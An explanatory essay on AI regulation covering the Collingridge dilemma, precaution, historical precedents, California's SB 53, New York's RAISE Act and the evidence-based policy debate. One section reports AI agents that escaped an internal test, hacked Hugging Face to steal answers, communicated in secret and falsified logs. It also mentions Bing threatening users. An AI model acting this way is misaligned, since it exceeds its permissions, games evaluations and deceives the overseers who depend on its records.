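# Regulating AI: Lessons from Earlier Technologies, Pauses and New Agencies

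## The dispute and the principles behind it

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, agencies and binding standards that governments use to try to limit the harm from AI systems while keeping the benefits. Most of these tools are older than AI. Governments already certify aircraft, approve medicines and let courts award damages for faulty goods. Many people would extend those methods to AI and tighten the rules as evidence of harm comes in. Others think AI is advancing too quickly for this, or could do irreparable damage. They call for a halt to development, a permanent ban on the most powerful systems, or a new agency, often an international one.

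### Frontier models, thresholds and tests

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Developers usually train them with very large amounts of computing power, and lawmakers often use that amount to decide which models a rule covers. This is practical because a company can estimate the number of calculations in a training run before it starts, while nobody can measure beforehand how dangerous the finished model will be. More computing power also tends to produce a more capable model. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites over a decade of evidence for this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic proposes compulsory testing for every model above a threshold of computing power. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. If engineers find ways to get the same abilities from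 a smaller training run, a risky model can fall below the threshold while a harmless one exceeds it.

These are called evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it refuses to help someone make a biological weapon.

Some proposals concern future superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Legal definitions can be wider. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and also any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the second test while still being worse than people at many tasks.

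One suspected route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process has begun across the industry and has made progress much faster since about the summer of 2026. If so, regulators have less time between generations of models, which matters a great deal to anyone who plans to wait for evidence.

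### What a government can do

The lightest interventions leave a company free to release what it likes. Liability rules let people injured by a product sue the maker for damages, which gives the maker a reason to take care. Disclosure rules require developers to report their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, but don't forbid any release. Sector rules govern a particular use of AI. A medical regulator sets conditions for software that reads X-rays, a banking regulator does the same for software that decides on loans, and neither needs a policy on AI in general.

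Pre-release approval goes further by barring a developer from selling or deploying a product until a regulator or authorised tester has cleared it, as happens with a new airliner or drug. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level, such as the one that an open letter called for in 2023. A ban has no planned end, and Vermeer (2024) uses this difference to separate the two in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. However, a pause that lasts until developers meet some very demanding condition may be hard to tell from a ban while it is in force. Pacing is milder than both, since companies only slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

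A national agency is a public body responsible for AI in one country, and an international agency is one that states set up by agreement. Either could administer nearly any of the rules above, so anyone who calls for an agency still has to choose what it would enforce. An international agency also needs a method of verification, which means checking, without relying on a company's or state's word, that it keeps a commitment. Vermeer notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

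### Too early to know, too late to steer

These instruments take effect at different moments in the life of a technology, and according to a well-known argument, none of those moments is a good one. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects and hard to steer once they are plain. The best-known statement of this argument, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," which Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints.

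The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why it is hard to regulate a new technology at the right time. Early on, the design keeps changing, and many effects appear only when large numbers of people use the product. By then, businesses have grown up around it, other people have adjusted their habits to it, and those with a stake in keeping it resist control.

Collingridge still saw some hope of control, and he advised societies on how to stay flexible. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect this advice. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to make decisions that they could later correct. This is easier in a system of many small units than in one with a few very large units that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few leading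 developers and enormous data centres, looks uncomfortably like the second kind.

The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma alone would suggest. Sometimes a new technology does harm in a familiar way. An engine's design may be new, but chemists already understand its exhaust, so regulators know what to limit. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes civil aviation and nuclear power as a different kind of success. Their risks were well controlled even though they were poorly understood, because the systems are complicated and disasters are too rare to teach much. A fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment, and engineers could build in several layers of protection so that one failure did not lead to catastrophe.

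The same article lists risks that have proved harder to manage, including those of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". That phrase fairly describes a general-purpose AI model, so AI seems to be one of the hard cases when it comes to knowledge. Control is easier as long as training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, because a regulator has only a few organisations to oversee. The regulator largely loses that advantage once a developer lets the public download a model.

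### Precaution and the burden of proof

Suppose nobody knows how many fish a fleet can take from a sea without ruining the stock. The fleet's owners can argue for waiting because there is no proof that the present catch does harm, and a cut would certainly put people out of work. A cautious official can argue for cutting the catch at once because there is no proof that the stock can bear it, a collapse might be permanent, and the fleet can always fish more later if the fears prove groundless. Both rely on the same ignorance, but they disagree about how to weigh the two possible mistakes and whether each could be reversed.

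In practice the first argument tends to win. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises work by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that political pressure pushes governments to read uncertain evidence optimistically, so fleets overfish even where laws exist to prevent it. Waiting does not always end badly. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads, and pollution controls largely caught up afterwards. But the article counts such late control as a success only where there are no sudden collapses or irreversible changes in nature. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether its harms will resemble smog, which builds up visibly and can be reduced with cleaner engines, or the collapse of a fish stock.

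The official's reasoning applies the precautionary principle, the view that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Governments endorsed a version for environmental policy in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, "lack of full scientific certainty" about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. This is much weaker than a ban on everything not proved safe, because it covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls only for measures that are worth their cost.

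That last condition introduces proportionality, the principle that a rule's burden should fit the size and likelihood of the harm it prevents. Supporters of disclosure duties and supporters of a ban can both accept the Rio wording and still disagree about which measure is proportionate. Delay also harms people. Amodei, whose father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived, gives great weight to AI's medical benefits in the same essay that argues for slower development.

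The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under liability, an injured person generally has to show that the product caused the injury. Under pre-release approval, the developer has to show that the product is acceptably safe, so a product with inconclusive test results stays off the market. A permanent ban puts the burden on whoever wants to lift it. Because evidence about the newest models is always thin, the burden and standard of proof can each matter more than any single test result. It is feasible for a developer to show that catastrophe is unlikely, but a requirement to show that it is impossible is in effect a ban.

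Those who distrust early rules draw their own principle from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and never reaches a central planner. Amodei applies this to regulation, saying that officials often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules end up both burdensome and ineffective. He reports the same problem inside Anthropic. When the company fixed a list of safety requirements for future models in its voluntary policy, items of little value tended to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Such mistakes are harder to fix in law, because a legislature can't change a statute as quickly as a company can change its own policy.

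Hayek's argument is weaker when a few companies hold the missing information, because a law can require them to disclose it. That is one reason disclosure duties appeal to people who agree on little else. These duties give a regulator the knowledge to write a better rule later, but they do not help if the first clear evidence of a danger is a disaster.

### Arguing from precedent

People who want to regulate AI like aircraft, and people who want to regulate it like nuclear material, are making the same kind of argument. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

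1. An earlier technology had a certain feature.
2. A certain rule worked for that technology because of that feature.
3. AI has the feature too.
4. So the rule will work for AI.

Advocates usually focus on the third premise, listing ways AI resembles a drug or a reactor. The second premise deserves more suspicion, because a rule may have worked for some other reason. If AI lacks whatever made the rule work, the resemblance is irrelevant.

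Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, shows how this can go wrong. Like nuclear technology, it has both military and civilian uses, and the United States tried to stop its spread with export controls, which ultimately failed. Successful nuclear control had depended on things that inspectors can find and count, such as fissile material and missiles, rather than on the mix of uses that the two technologies share. Encryption consists mostly of knowledge and software.

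Vermeer compares four earlier technologies on points of this sort. The entries for genetic engineering describe policy in the mid-1970s.

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Both military and civilian uses? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical parts that a government can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
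| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

AI does not fit neatly into any row. The specialised chips used to train a frontier model are physical goods, so a government can track them and restrict their export. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. A precedent from nuclear control might therefore apply to the chips but not to the weights, and Vermeer warns policymakers against any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights. He concludes that different kinds of AI need different governance models, with something like nuclear governance for systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, and something like internet governance for systems that pose little risk.

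A precedent can also stop fitting as the technology changes. Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for current models, since all are useful products that can kill many people if designed or used badly. But he says the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material, in which case his proposed rules would be too weak.

### Who stood where at the end of 2026

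President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summed up his attitude in September as "all gas, no brakes", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among legislators. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejects a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Policy writers who have little else in common also oppose sweeping new measures. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for light-touch legislation on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, would use existing laws, and suspect that the talk of a slowdown has more to do with the AI companies' finances than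 with safety.

Many of those who want more than this now support both familiar regulation and a slowdown. In June, Amodei wanted an approval process modeled on the one for aircraft, and by September he also wanted pacing. ABC News reported that OpenAI supports pacing together with national testing requirements and incident-reporting rules. Altman has stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would permanently ban superintelligence, impose a pause on the most advanced systems until safety rules exist, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write those rules, and after that require approval before deployment. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

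That control ends in January 2027, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports their argument that AI's rapid growth demands action. Safety campaigners want them to start with bills on emergency shutdown and incident reporting, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but Giella suggests he might reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

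## The programme for evidence-based AI policy

One way to ease the Collingridge dilemma is to shorten the period when nobody knows enough to regulate well. In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 19 co-authors published a programme for doing this in the journal *Science*. They want scientific findings about harms and remedies to guide AI policy, and they want policy to help produce such findings faster. Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the second aim should keep a shortage of good evidence from paralysing governments.

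### What counts as evidence

Policy fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials usually look for randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments at random, or for observations of many patients. Economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. A central bank can't give half the country a different interest rate and compare the results, and it has to act before inflation appears.

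Some AI risks are easier to test than others. A tester can put a model through the same hacking exercise a thousand times, which is close to a laboratory trial. Nobody can run a trial in which a model escapes its developer's control and spreads through the economy, so evidence about that risk has to come from theory, small experiments and near misses. A regulator who demanded the standard of proof used in medicine for every risk would act on biased hiring software but ignore the larger dangers until one of them happened.

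Bommasani and his co-authors ask researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible, though they don't settle on a single standard. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if an ordinary web search turns up the same instructions. The idea is useful for choosing remedies because it helps governments avoid blaming AI for problems that would remain without it.

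### Producing more of it

The *Science* paper proposes encouraging developers to have outsiders test their models before release. Compulsory testing as a condition of release goes further and has its own precedents. The paper also calls for developers and testers to publish the conditions of each test, including who paid for it, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to report unfavourable results. Without those details, readers can't judge how much weight to give a finding of "no dangerous abilities".

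The programme would require major developers to disclose their safety practices. Most of the 14 large AI companies in a 2024 index scored poorly on explaining how they reduce risk. Many existing rules require companies to share such information only with governments, but the programme would make much of it public, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to spot a harm.

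Tests before release can't show what happens once millions of people use a model, so the programme includes monitoring after release. Its example is the database of cyber incidents that a US federal agency runs. An equivalent for AI would need rules on who has to report, what counts as an incident and whom to tell. Deciding what counts as an incident has since caused a good deal of trouble in California.

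Independent researchers can lose access to a model or be sued for testing whether criminals could misuse it. Such tests often require "jailbreaking" the model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and most developers' terms of service forbid this. The programme would create a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who follow set rules and report flaws responsibly. About 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in 2024, and American law already has something similar for cybersecurity.

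Finally, someone has to make sense of the findings. The programme's model for this is the International AI Safety Report, which is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and patterned on the United Nations' climate panel. Ninety-six experts wrote the 2025 edition, with advisers nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. The writers kept full control of the content. As well as considering peer review, they judged each source on its originality, influence and openness about methods and limitations.

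That edition found that AI was already causing harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or unreliable output and breaches of privacy. It found only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control. The finding on hacking soon looked out of date. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) described models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common starting point, but it can assess only the evidence that companies and researchers share.

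### The programme in state law

California and New York have turned much of this into law. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. He said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group after the veto, recommended that the state trust companies to manage their risks but verify what they say. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53.

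Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. The law forbids misleading statements about any of this and protects employees who report dangers.

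A catastrophic risk, for these purposes, is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition applies the idea of marginal risk by excluding information that people can already find elsewhere.

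The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these definitions. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, in that a developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject in California and "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in New York.

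| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
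| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Required, with renewal every two years; developers pay the regulator's costs |
| First yearly state report on incidents | Due from January 2027 | Due from January 2028 |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

To prepare for its RAISE Act, New York opened an AI safety registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

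A fine of $1 million is tiny for companies of this size and will not deter one that stands to gain much more by staying quiet. The penalties may still matter, because a court case would expose a developer's internal records and embarrass it in public.

### What the disclosures have revealed

The public has learned little so far from the mandatory incident reports. California's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies do publish their frameworks and risk summaries, but the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

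The law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step supervision, had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the test's answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate in secret, and that 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs.

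A California emergency official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The OpenAI exercise tested hacking rather than deception, so the falsified logs arguably should have qualified, but the state apparently reads its law more narrowly. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments had limited some of the reportable incidents to cases of actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

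What the public knows about the attack therefore came from OpenAI and from two research groups it chose to let in, METR and Redwood Research. Their inquiry was better than none, but the company under investigation set its scope. OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure.

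No one outside the companies knows how well they follow SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which pointed out that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

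California has since changed course. In September Newsom ordered new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes them as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, was one of the advisers.

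Supporters of the evidence-based approach can fairly call this a success, because evidence appeared and the state responded. But the evidence came from an incident that the reporting law did not cover. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it, and a former OpenAI employee estimates the earlier bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who urged the veto, say they don't regret doing so.

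### The tobacco objection

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for proof can prevent anyone from finding it, and supports this with the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The paper prints both remarks, with the subjects blanked out, beside a passage from the 2024 congressional letter against SB 1047, and invites readers to guess which is which.

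The resemblance is uncomfortable, though similar words don't prove similar motives. Tobacco and oil companies knew a great deal about the damage and used the remaining doubts to delay regulation. AI companies also have money at stake and information that outsiders lack. But smokers were already dying in 1965, while the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened and may never happen. Some AI companies are also asking for tougher rules. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack they called for a stronger SB 53. The precedent is a good reason to force companies to reveal what they know, but it is much less useful for deciding which uses of AI a government should restrict.

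The evidence has problems besides bad faith. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure easily. They can readily check whether a model makes openly racist statements, but it is harder to detect the subtler associations that remain after its developer has trained it not to make them. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded.

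Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which cost less and produce the missing information.

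They list 15 goals of the second kind. Governments would set up AI institutes. Developers would register their frontier models, report incidents, and document such things as risk assessments, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Most of the list is paperwork by design. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent can use the document in court. A company that looks hard for problems may therefore be worse off than one that never looks. If every developer has to keep records, developers no longer gain by not looking, and courts can compare a careless developer's records with those of its competitors.

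The paper then checks seven jurisdictions against the list as of February 2025. The European Union fully met nine of the goals and partly met five more. Brazil, China and South Korea fully met three each. Canada, Britain and the United States each met only one, by having an AI institute. None of the seven had given courts the power to compare developers' records. The count measures whether rules exist, not whether they work. California would now score well on risk assessments, security, whistleblowers and incident reports, but its incident rule missed the incident people most wanted to know about.

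### How far the two papers disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues wrote five months before the *Science* paper appeared, and were criticising a 2024 article by 17 researchers, all of whom later signed the *Science* paper. The 2024 article said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. It offered four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, which Casper and colleagues considered too vague to use. They also complained that five of the article's authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

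The *Science* paper addresses much of this criticism. It drops the sentence about a high standard, replaces the milestones with specific mechanisms, lists its authors' business interests and cites the critics on how people have misused calls for evidence. It also uses tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of what to avoid.

The *Science* paper and its critics still differ on some points. The paper proposes to "incentivize" testing before release, while the critics would allow governments to require independent risk assessments. The paper also cautions against relying too heavily on computing power to decide whom a rule covers. The critics reply that a crude threshold does little damage when a mistake only leads to some extra paperwork, and they seem right about that, at least for large companies. People also disagree about marginal risk. The investor Martin Casado has used it to argue that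 governments should not adopt new kinds of rules until researchers understand what risk AI adds.

Neither paper settles how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may do. The *Science* paper suggests if-then rules, in which a government decides in advance what it will do if a particular finding appears. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be able to design a pathogen might still agree on what should happen if one can. But somebody has to choose which finding triggers the rule, and that means deciding how much proof is enough.

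### A threshold for acting early

Simple arithmetic can at least show where people disagree. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of any real risk. Let *p* be the chance that a serious harm arrives before better evidence does, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of that loss that a rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. Acting now is worthwhile if

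*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*.

Suppose the rule costs $10 billion and would prevent a fifth of a $1 trillion loss. It would save $200 billion if the harm occurred, so its expected savings exceed its cost once the probability of harm, *p*, is above 10/200, or 5%. A government that waited for proof, or even until the harm was more likely than not, would wait far too long.

Someone who puts the chance at 4% should oppose this rule and someone who puts it at 6% should support it, but no data can show which estimate is right for an event that has never happened. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Sayash Kapoor have argued that such estimates are not meaningful because there is no past data to check them against.

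That criticism has less force when the rule is cheap. Suppose a disclosure law costs $100 million and prevents only 1% of the same loss. It saves $10 billion if the harm occurs, so the probability of harm needed to justify it falls to 1%. Someone who doesn't know whether the true probability is 3% or 30% can still support the law.

The formula leaves out what a government learns by waiting. An early rule may address the wrong danger, and the legislature may never replace it once companies and officials have adapted to it. If keeping its options open is worth $4 billion to the government, the threshold for the $10 billion rule rises to 14/200, or 7%. But some rules also produce information, which lowers the threshold, and this is the argument for process regulation. If the rule instead produces evidence worth $4 billion, and waiting has no special value, the threshold drops to 3%.

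Other omissions are harder to repair. *C* should include the benefits that a rule delays, such as new medicines, but these are about as uncertain as the harms. A total in dollars gives the same weight to a loss spread thinly over everyone as to one that ruins a few people. It is also a suitable measure only if society can absorb the loss and carry on, so it fails for harms that can't be corrected later.

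### Regulators that keep learning

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology regulation, think the choice between acting too early and acting too late is a false one, because it assumes that a government has only one chance to get the rules right. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Regulators of AI may be making a similar mistake without knowing it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore want them to collect evidence at every stage of a rule's life, change the rule as the evidence requires, and review how well their own methods of learning work.

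They admit that this is difficult, because agreement on a rule is hard to win and institutions prefer stability. Companies also struggle to plan around a rule that changes every year. As the two state laws show, much depends on who has the power to make changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation doubts that the department will persuade the legislature. If it doesn't, the law's threshold of computing power will gradually go out of date. New York's new office can write rules, as the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so it can correct some mistakes without a new statute.

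Regulators also need staff who can understand what companies send them. The Reason Foundation fears that the quarterly risk summaries will become a formality, which developers file even when nothing has changed and from which nobody learns anything. That danger is greatest where the staff is small. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

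## Treating AI like electricity or the internet

The faster AI changes ordinary life, the less time regulators have to learn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the big changes to take decades, as they argued in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The title misled some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may slip out of human control, and they think people can stay in charge of it without drastic new policies.

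### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people conflate when they say that AI is moving fast. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but to benefit, a hospital needs a product built on the model, evidence that the product works on its patients, and staff who know when to distrust it.

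Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms in many industries had to discover these changes by experimenting, because nobody could have worked them out from the design of a dynamo.

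Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because learning by trial and error on the road is dangerous. By contrast, the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself.

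If AI does most of its good and harm where people use it, the agencies that already regulate those uses are well placed to oversee it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, oversees AI in medical devices. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Cruise, a robotaxi company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious competitor. Sometimes a rule speeds up adoption. Drone registrations rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration settled the rules for small drones in 2016.

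The two authors admit that social media is a difficult case. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out whether a fault in the car caused it. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm made a teenager depressed, and regulators have been slow to act. The authors expect some uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media. A general-purpose chatbot looks closer to social media, since it gives medical, legal and financial advice in the same conversation and has no regulator of its own.

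A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. A legislator could accept their view of the pace of change and still vote for such laws.

### Resilience or restriction

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. It involves acting before a disaster to limit the damage afterwards, with many layers of defence controlled by different groups. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few groups through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

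They doubt that a developer can build a model that nobody can misuse. For example, a criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password could ask one model to summarise the employee's public posts and another to write a friendly email. Neither request is suspicious, and neither model is given any information about the plan that connects them. A developer could stop its model from writing persuasive emails, but that would also stop honest businesses from using it to write them. The better defences are those that act later in the attack.

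| Danger | Restricting the model | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | Make models refuse to write persuasive messages | Email filters, safer browsers, staff training |
| Attacks on software | Withhold models that are good at finding flaws | Use the same models to find and fix flaws first; pay people who report them |
| Biological weapons | Limit who can use or build capable models | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; track dangerous materials |

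They also think nonproliferation will get harder to enforce. The knowledge needed to train a capable model is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people to keep the same control. Concentration is also dangerous because when thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A country that has relied on keeping a model secret has few other protections if someone steals it.

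Most of the measures on their list would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government. But their Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that some others, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible for most policies, but it works badly for open-weight models because a government that changes its policy can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

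### The internet and encryption

The internet is the best evidence that resilience can work. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan recalled in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that it made new kinds of attack possible, including worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, paying outsiders to report flaws and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that search for flaws on a scale no human can match have been free for years, and they have often helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But the transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

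Private bodies did much of the governing of the internet. The American government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but in 1995 it stopped funding the main public network and handed the infrastructure to private companies. Engineers set the technical standards through open discussion, and once refused a government request to change them to make lawful surveillance easier. Vermeer thinks this may be a best case for leaving a technology to the private sector. However, hardly anyone at the start saw the internet as a threat to life or national security, whereas people have associated AI with such threats from the beginning. The internet's example is therefore weak evidence about how to govern AI.

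People who warn against controlling a technology usually cite encryption. In the 1970s officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding of encryption research. When that failed, they invoked arms-export rules against an academic conference, which led to a hearing in Congress. From 1979 the agency had more success by talking to the researchers, who came to accept a limited security review of their work.

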